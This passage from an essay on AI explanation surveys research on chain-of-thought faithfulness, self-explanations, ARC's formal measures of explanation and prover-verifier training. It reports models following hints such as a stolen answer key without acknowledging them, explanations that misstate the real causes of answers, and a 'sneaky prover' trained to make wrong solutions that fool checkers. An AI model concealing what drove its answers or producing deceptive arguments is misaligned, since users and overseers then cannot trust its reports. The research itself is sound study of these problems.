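These percentages depend heavily on who decides what counts as an acknowledgement. Young used two graders. One was Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The other accepted any chain of thought that contained certain telltale phrases and passed the rest to a panel of three models. Their results, in per cent, were:

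| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| the model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| a Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| the question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| the automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| a stolen answer key gives this answer | 79.4 | 88.4 |

By one measure the models were bad at admitting that they had deferred to a professor, but by the other they almost always admitted it, probably because a chain of thought can mention the professor and then give different grounds for the answer. The choice of grader may also partly explain why Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1, 74.8%, is nearly twice the earlier one, though Young's hints were also more explicit.

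In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers shown to users did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young concludes that the models suppress the acknowledgement. That may be too strong, because the prompt asked them only to select an answer, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning. Still, a user who doesn't open the chain of thought will usually not find out about the hint.

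In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it no longer had a workable test of faithfulness, because its newer models rarely followed such hints. That conclusion was premature, since the leading models of mid-2026 still follow hints, although less often when the hint is wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models follow wrong hints fairly often and rarely mention them, at least in the reasoning summaries that OpenAI provides. Anthropic calls the verbalized reasoning of its Claude Opus 4.8 "a good reflection of its subsequent behavior". This means that the model does what its reasoning leads one to expect, but a chain of thought could meet that standard while leaving out a hint the model followed.

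*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is plausible, since a hint may lead a model to reconsider an option, find an argument for it and choose it because of that argument. The chain of thought would then state a real cause of the answer and omit an earlier one, and every explanation omits some causes. The omission still matters if knowing about the hint would change how the reader judges the answer, as it would for most readers if the hint came from a stolen answer key.

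Hints can also be correct, and the model then gives a true answer with an argument that may have had little to do with how it reached that answer. DeepSeek-R1 seems particularly unlikely to acknowledge such hints. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

Explanations can also be unfaithful without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models sometimes give the same answer to two contradictory questions and support it with different reasoning each time. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automatic search for factors that influence a model's decisions but never appear as justifications in its reasoning. One example comes from Claude Sonnet 4's decisions on loan applications.

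*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises work finding that models' reasoning tends to be more faithful when they need it to get the answer. This makes sense, since a model that can add 36 and 59 in one step does not need a written calculation, while a model working on a long proof has to store its intermediate results somewhere. But the paper also cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, so the length of a chain of thought does not show how much of it the model needed.

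### Predicting the next answer

One can also test whether an explanation helps predict what the model will do next, rather than look for a cause it omits. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 help readers predict the models' answers to related questions. In one example, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because a BLT contains bacon and people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, do not commonly eat pork. This explanation was factually accurate but misleading about GPT-4's other answers. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, but it said that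 it isn't.

On yes-or-no questions, the predictions people drew from the explanations were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Explanations the model wrote before answering were not substantially better than those it wrote afterwards. How plausible people found an explanation was unrelated to how well it predicted the model's answers, which is another reason to doubt that training models on human approval improves their explanations.

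A score of 80% is hard to interpret, though, because readers could have predicted many of the answers without any explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, corrected for this. They gave 18 models short descriptions and asked questions about them, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Five other models then predicted each model's answer for a second case, such as a patient differing from the first in at most two respects. They predicted it once from the first answer alone and once with the explanation as well.

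The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation scores 30%, because it added 9 of a possible 30 points. An explanation that doesn't help scores zero, and a misleading one scores below zero. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so each model's explanations helped on average. No model could have scored 100%, because models do not always give the same answer to the same question. Qwen3-32B, for example, could have scored at most about 78%, and it scored 36%.

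In 5 to 15% of cases, however, all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. In one of these, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on, citing the principle that one should not take active measures when the numbers are equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. Explanations of moral choices like this one were the least informative in the study, scoring 6% on average, compared with 43% for explanations of diabetes diagnoses.

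The 2023 and 2026 studies differ more in their conclusions than in their findings. Chen and colleagues emphasised the one prediction in five that failed, whereas Mayne and colleagues emphasised that predictions improved. Models have changed since GPT-4, but the two tests used different questions and measures, so they cannot show how much self-explanations have improved. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested human readers as well as models, and Mayne and colleagues count its results as positive too.

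Real requests rarely differ in a few neat respects, as patient records do. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and then edited the prompts to find its cause. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to describe code with a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. Despite the input names, the function adds `min` to a random whole number below `max`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 or made a similar mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed the inputs `a` and `b`, it did so in only 1 of 30, so a faithful explanation of the mistake would have to mention the original names.

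Karvonen and colleagues trained models on thousands of such experiments to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved, including on hint experiments, which were not part of their training. Training them to write explanations in their own words worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific claims about other cases were often false.

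It is unclear whether a model has any special access to its own reasons. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, and scores fell by 1.7 to 4.3 points. This suggests that models have a little special access, but that most of what made an explanation useful was available to an outsider. Karvonen and colleagues trained one model on data about another and found that it predicted the second model's behaviour as well as the second model did. They tested only two fairly small models, so their result doesn't rule out a small advantage in larger ones.

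### People misreport their reasons too

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reached a similar view of people in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers tended to choose the one furthest to the right. When asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings. None mentioned the position, and when the experimenters suggested it, nearly all of them denied that it had played a part.

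Nisbett and Wilson also found that outsiders who only heard a description of an experiment often guessed the same reasons that participants gave for their own behaviour. They concluded that people asked about their reasons often work out a sensible reason for someone to act that way instead of looking inward, and are right when that reason happens to be the real one. This is close to Anthropic's account of how Claude came to describe carrying the 1.

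The comparison with people undermines the claim that they have a reliable ability to report their own reasons that machines lack, but it does not make the machines' reports any more accurate. It is also little help in estimating how often each misreports its reasons, since nobody has given people and models the same tests. Most people also have years of experience in judging when to doubt another person's account of their motives, and they lack that experience with language models.

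### What an unfaithful explanation is good for

When an explanation sounds good but does not state what produced the answer, whether it is a worthless fabrication depends on what the explanation is for.

A model's explanation can answer the question *why is it so?* even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. A child who doesn't know why 36 + 59 makes 95 can learn it from Claude's account of carrying the 1, and can check every step with pencil and paper, whether or not Claude carried anything. Mathematicians likewise check a proof, and have never expected it to record how its author came to believe the theorem, which may have been through a hunch, a drawing or a remark by a colleague.

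A reader who cannot check an explanation has to rely on its source, and so needs evidence that the source's explanations are usually correct. The same evidence makes a textbook trustworthy. Faithfulness is the wrong thing to look for even in this case, because the program that reports looking at the last digit is completely faithful, yet its rule about divisibility is false.

The argument is right if the question is whether to trust the system on the next case. The program that looks at the last digit but cites the sum of the digits gave the right answer about 123,456,789, and its explanation was correct. A user who believed that it had added up the digits would therefore have good reason to rely on it, but it would then answer that 9 divides 19 and does not divide 18. A program that used the last digit and said so would make the same mistakes, but anyone who knows the digit-sum rule could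 predict them.

Herrewijnen and colleagues seem to hold both that a model's explanations should be treated as arguments for people to assess, rather than as reports of how it reasoned, and that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. These views are compatible if acting on an explanation means relying on what it implies about the model. A doctor can check a model's argument for a diagnosis against the patient's test results without relying on it as a report of how the model reasoned. But a hospital does rely on what the explanations imply about the model if it lets the model diagnose the next thousand patients because its arguments looked sound.

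For some answers, the only thing to check is the model's own reasons. If a model rejects a loan application and cites the applicant's income, there may be no independent fact that makes the rejection right, as there is for the answer to a sum. The explanation's only purpose is to tell the applicant what would have led to a different decision. It fails to do this if the model was responding to something other than income, because earning more will not help.

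Even where faithfulness matters, an explanation is only one source of evidence about how a system will behave. A user can also test the program on 18 and 19 or, as with the lamp box, rely on a long record without errors.

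## Attempts to measure explanation formally

Lean's kernel applies an exact standard for valid proofs, but no comparable standard exists for good explanations. The philosophical accounts all have exceptions, and referees and AI judges rely on their impressions. Some researchers have therefore looked for properties of good explanations that a computer could calculate or check. Many of their proposals come from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that wants to predict what neural networks will do by analysing how they work.

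### Reasons that prove nothing

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Long before they had any prospect of a proof, mathematicians believed that there are infinitely many such pairs and could estimate how many there are below a given number. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) uses this estimate as an example of a reason that is not a proof.

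A random number up to N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a million, that is about 1 in 14. If the primality of x were independent of that of x + 2, both would be prime with a probability of about 1/(ln N)², or 1 in 191. That predicts about N/(ln N)² such pairs below N, or about 5,200 below a million. Small numbers are prime more often than large ones, so adding up the probabilities for each number gives a better estimate of about 6,250. Both estimates grow without limit as N increases, so there should be infinitely many such pairs.

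But x and x + 2 are not quite independent. They are both odd half the time, while two unrelated numbers are both odd only a quarter of the time, which doubles the estimate. The chance that neither is a multiple of 3 is 1/3, compared with 4/9 for unrelated numbers, which lowers the estimate by a quarter. The primes 5, 7, 11 and so on lower it a little more. Together, these corrections raise the estimate by about 32%, to roughly 8,250 pairs below a million, compared with the true number of 8,169.

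Someone who follows the estimate learns why twin primes should keep appearing, but has no proof that they do. This is the reverse of the Riemann case, where someone who trusts the kernel's check of the proof can be sure the theorem is true without knowing why.

The main step, which Christiano and colleagues call the *presumption of independence*, is to multiply the probabilities of two events when there is no known connection between them. Its conclusions are always open to revision. For example, it predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, until one notices that one number in each pair must be even. It also predicts about three solutions of a³ + b³ = c³ among the numbers up to a million, with about a 5% chance of none. There are none, because any large solution would have to come from a smaller one by a certain formula, so if there are no small solutions there are none at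 all.

Christiano and colleagues want a counterpart to the proof checker called a *heuristic estimator*, a program that takes a quantity and any number of arguments about it and returns a best guess. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* illustrates this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. Without any arguments, the program should guess 4.5 for each of the 20 digits, for a total of 90. A calculation showing that the first digit is 5 should raise the guess to 90.5, and another showing that the second is 4 should bring it back to 90.

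In 2022 Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a good estimator should have, such as ignoring repeated arguments, and knew of no program that had all six. They did not require every argument to improve the guess. If the true sum were 85, for example, the first calculation would have moved the guess in the wrong direction, even though it contained no mistake.

Even a perfect estimator would not measure explanation. Calculating a digit changes the estimate but doesn't explain why the digit is 5, so the estimator would not distinguish a check from an explanation. Christiano and colleagues do think that analysing a system's structure reveals something about *why* a quantity has its value that testing random cases does not, but they admit that they cannot make this distinction precise.

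### The price of an explanation in bits

Jacob Hilton proposed a way to score explanations in the Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024). The method measures surprise in bits. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so one heads from a fair coin carries one bit and ten heads in a row carry ten. An explanation's score is the surprise in the explanation itself plus the surprise that remains once one has it, and lower scores are better.

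Hilton's example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. Its top and bottom halves each combine these inputs through seven gates, some of them AND and some OR, with NOT gates scattered among the wires. A last gate combines the two halves. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. These are the scores of four explanations, each of which adds to the one before:

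| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| the last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each output carries one bit of surprise, the same as a fair coin landing heads. An OR gate with two random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so noticing that the last gate is an OR reduces the surprise to 0.415 bits per output. Specifying the gate adds one bit to the explanation, because it could have been an AND.

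The two halves have 15 pairs of corresponding wires. In eight pairs, exactly one wire has a NOT gate, and in the other seven, both do or neither does. This pattern adds 15 bits to the explanation and makes the halves disagree slightly more often, which raises the chance of TRUE to 78.1%.

The seven pairs of gates add the last seven bits and complete the explanation. "Not (p and q)" means the same as "(not p) or (not q)", so swapping the ANDs and ORs in a circuit and flipping the right wires turns it into its negation. The bottom half is therefore true exactly when the top half is false, so one of them is always true and the OR gate always outputs TRUE.

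The pattern of NOT gates is essential to this explanation, but on its own it improves the total by less than a tenth of a bit, so someone searching for explanations one step at a time might well discard it.

The method also gives sensible results for some other examples. The sixteen six-digit numbers from the calculator keypad are all divisible by 37. Each had a 1 in 37 chance of this, or 5.2 bits of surprise, for a total of 83 bits. The explanation, that the digits are evenly spaced, relies on only two lucky facts, that 37 divides 111,111 and 12,210. These total 10.4 bits and leave nothing unexplained. Where no explanation scores better than a list of cases, Hilton accepts the list. That may be right for the colouring problem that first becomes impossible at 7,825.

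But it is not clear whether noticing the even spacing should also add bits, or how many. The circuit raises the same difficulty. The last gate adds one bit only if AND and OR are the only options. If all sixteen possible two-input gates were equally likely, the OR would add four bits. Hilton acknowledges that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

This choice represents what someone expected before hearing the explanation. Surprise accounting therefore depends on a reader's expectations, but it does not measure whether the reader can follow the explanation, and the 23 bits would be the same for someone who had never heard of a logic gate.

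### Must every coincidence have a reason?

If a list of cases can be the best explanation of a fact, some striking facts may have no better explanation than that. The mathematician Timothy Gowers thinks this unlikely. His *no-coincidence principle* is that an "apparently outrageous coincidence" in mathematics always has a reason. For example, if the digit 3 made up 11% of the decimals of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find out why.

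Eric Neyman turned a version of this principle into a precise conjecture in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). It concerns circuits that take 3n bits, return 3n bits, and are *reversible*, meaning they never give the same output for two different inputs. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

For n = 10, there are 1,048,576 inputs that end in ten zeros. If the outputs were random, each would have a 1/1,024 chance of ending in ten zeros, so about a thousand should. The probability that none does is less than one in 10⁴⁴⁴. Some circuits nevertheless have this property for an obvious reason. For instance, a circuit that flips every bit turns the zeros at the end into ones.

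The conjecture is that there is a checking program that runs in polynomial time, takes a circuit and a piece of text called *advice*, and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with the property, some advice of polynomial length makes the program accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes the program accept.

The advice serves as an explanation and resembles a certificate for a problem in NP. If the second condition covered every circuit that lacks the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, meaning that every "no" answer to a problem in NP would also have a short certificate. Most complexity theorists think NP = coNP is false. The 99% threshold makes the conjecture much weaker, because it lets the checker accept some circuits that lack the property.

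A circuit that leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the rest without any pattern has the property with a probability of about 37%. The checker must accept every such circuit that has the property, so it will probably also accept some that don't. Accepted advice can therefore "explain" something false. On Bromberger's view that a why-question presupposes the truth of its topic, this is not an explanation. The advice is a reason to take the coincidence seriously, as is the estimate for twin primes.

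One objection to the conjecture is that some statements are true for no reason. Of a thousand statements that each have a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck. Neyman's coincidence is meant to avoid this problem by being so improbable, for large n, that luck should not produce it even once among all circuits of a reasonable size. This makes the conjecture more plausible, though it does not rule out structure that takes too long to describe.

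A different worry is that the conjecture could be true for a boring reason. Neyman's group first considered a version about circuits that always output TRUE, but a checker could try a few inputs and ignore the advice. Neyman thinks unsatisfying reasons are more likely to make the present version true than false. The sceptical notes in *refuting NCP* go further, predicting that the principle will hold for many systems for "dumb reasons" and fail in general.

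Many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. Neyman suspects that if it is true, the standard axioms of mathematics cannot settle it. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, even a slightly weakened version implies much stronger ones.

In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) propose a version of the conjecture for neural networks with random weights. In their version, the coincidence is that no input from a given set produces only negative outputs. They needed networks whose outputs for different inputs are nearly independent, as with random reversible circuits. They showed that very wide networks behave this way exactly when the function each unit applies is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. They take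 no position on whether the conjecture is true, but note that if it is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, including inside AI models.

### Explanations for algorithms to read

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants explanations of trained networks, which perform far better than random ones, but it does not expect people to understand these explanations. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), an explanation may be as large and as incomprehensible as the network itself. An algorithm would use it to estimate, for example, how often the network would do something catastrophic. Such a text could count as an explanation before anybody understood it only on an ontic account.

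Under ARC's first definition, an "explanation" could be just the number that the algorithm was supposed to estimate. To close this loophole, ARC now requires the explanation to help answer randomly chosen questions about the network. This requirement is close to Woodward's what-if criterion.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also forbids its algorithm to assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones, which would be something like answering what-if questions by recalculation. Suppose a network outputs 1 on a hundred tested inputs, and the algorithm otherwise expects an average of 0. Ordinary sampling would estimate an average of 1. ARC's algorithm may count only those hundred inputs as 1 and must keep its estimate of 0 for the others, unless the explanation gives a reason to change it. ARC calls such an algorithm *mechanistic*, though *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* concedes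 that the word still has no clear definition.

The approach has worked for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied such networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each. They calculated how the units' average activity and the relations between units change from layer to layer. For the same amount of computation, this estimated the networks' average output better than sampling did, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. However, random networks have no learnt structure to explain, and ARC reports that it does not fully understand a single non-trivial case with such structure.

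A former ARC researcher doubts that the plan can succeed. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* points out that a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and nothing inside the network explains this further. But if researchers can accept that as a brute fact, they could also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as one. The explanation would then be useless for safety. In 2026 an ARC researcher replied that only facts about the data may now count as brute facts, and that the explanation should use the simplest ones. The fact about Obama is simple, while the claim that the model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself. This rule is reasonable, but nobody has yet tried it on a realistic model.

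An explanation may also be hard to find. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. In principle, a network's behaviour could likewise have a reason that nobody could extract from the finished weights. ARC therefore plans to build the explanation during training, as the network's structure forms.

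### Shorter proofs about a small network

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues tested a measure of explanation on small transformers, the type of network behind language models. They trained the networks to pick the largest number from a short list, then proved that each one gives the right answer for at least a certain share of lists.

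Suppose each list contains four whole numbers from 0 to 63. A brute-force proof consists of running the network on all 16,777,216 lists, which establishes its exact accuracy. A trivial proof establishes only that the accuracy is at least 0%. Between these are proofs that use some knowledge of how the network works. If the network pays most attention to the largest number and copies the number it attends to, much of the proof can deal with pairs of numbers, of which there are only 4,096. The proof must then account for anything else in the network that might interfere.

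Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies and applied them to networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs went with more understanding of the network, and a more faithful account of how it worked gave a higher guaranteed accuracy. Length here means the amount of computation a proof requires, since a program that tries every list takes only a few lines to write.

The shorter proofs also guaranteed less, largely because a proof must allow for the worst case of every small interaction in the network. If a hundred small effects can each shift a result by one unit up or down, a proof has to allow for a shift of a hundred. If the effects are unrelated, they mostly cancel out and the total is typically about ten. Proving that they are unrelated is very hard, but the presumption of independence lets one assume it until there is a reason not to. Hilton reports that a heuristic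 explanation of the same kind of network came much closer to its true accuracy than the proofs did.

The networks had a single layer and performed a toy task. Gross and colleagues could not do much to shorten the part of the proof about copying, and the proofs led to no qualitatively new insight into the networks. The method tested explanations that the researchers already had. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends it for assessing how accurate and simple an explanation is.

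A short proof of this sort shows that its author used some structure in the network, since otherwise they would have had to try every list, but readers may not be able to see that structure. Zagier's one-sentence proof is baffling, and the Riemann proof became two hundred times shorter before anyone had explained it. Brevity, like the economy of patterns in Kitcher's account, is possible without explanation. In the study of nine proofs about a cubic equation, mathematicians preferred the short prose proof to both the longer two-column version and the even shorter one-line proof. This suggests that brevity helps up to a point, which depends on what readers can fill in for themselves.

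### Training a model to be easy to check

Another approach puts a reader into the measure from the start. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI used the roles of prover and verifier, familiar from zero-knowledge proofs, to train language models on school mathematics problems. The training repeats three steps:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a written solution is correct.
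2. A larger model, the helpful prover, learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. A sneaky prover learns to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts, and these become training material for the next verifier.

Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People with little time to judge each solution got better at judging the helpful prover's work but worse at judging the sneaky prover's, so training against a small model had also produced errors that were harder for people to spot.

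Models trained only to get the right answer were more accurate than models trained for checkability, but their solutions became harder for people to check. The loss of accuracy from checkability training is unsurprising, because the prover gets little reward for a correct solution that the verifier can't follow, so training discourages methods that the prover can't make convincing. Having one model solve the problem and another rewrite its solution for the verifier would preserve the accuracy, but the rewritten argument might not be the one that led to the answer.

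The models and problems are old now, but the method still shows the difference between checking and explaining. A verifier can easily check by long division that 9 divides 123,456,789, so it would have no reason to prefer the digit rule. A small verifier might also favour the two-column proof about the cubic equation over the prose one. The result always depends on who is checking, as expected on an epistemic account of explanation, but the checker only has to decide whether the solution is right.

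A game would come closer to measuring explanation if it rewarded the prover when the reader could afterwards solve a related problem that had been too hard before. For example, if the reader had to go on from the largest product of three numbers to the largest sum of their squares, the prover would earn more for the averaging argument than for the identity with cube roots.
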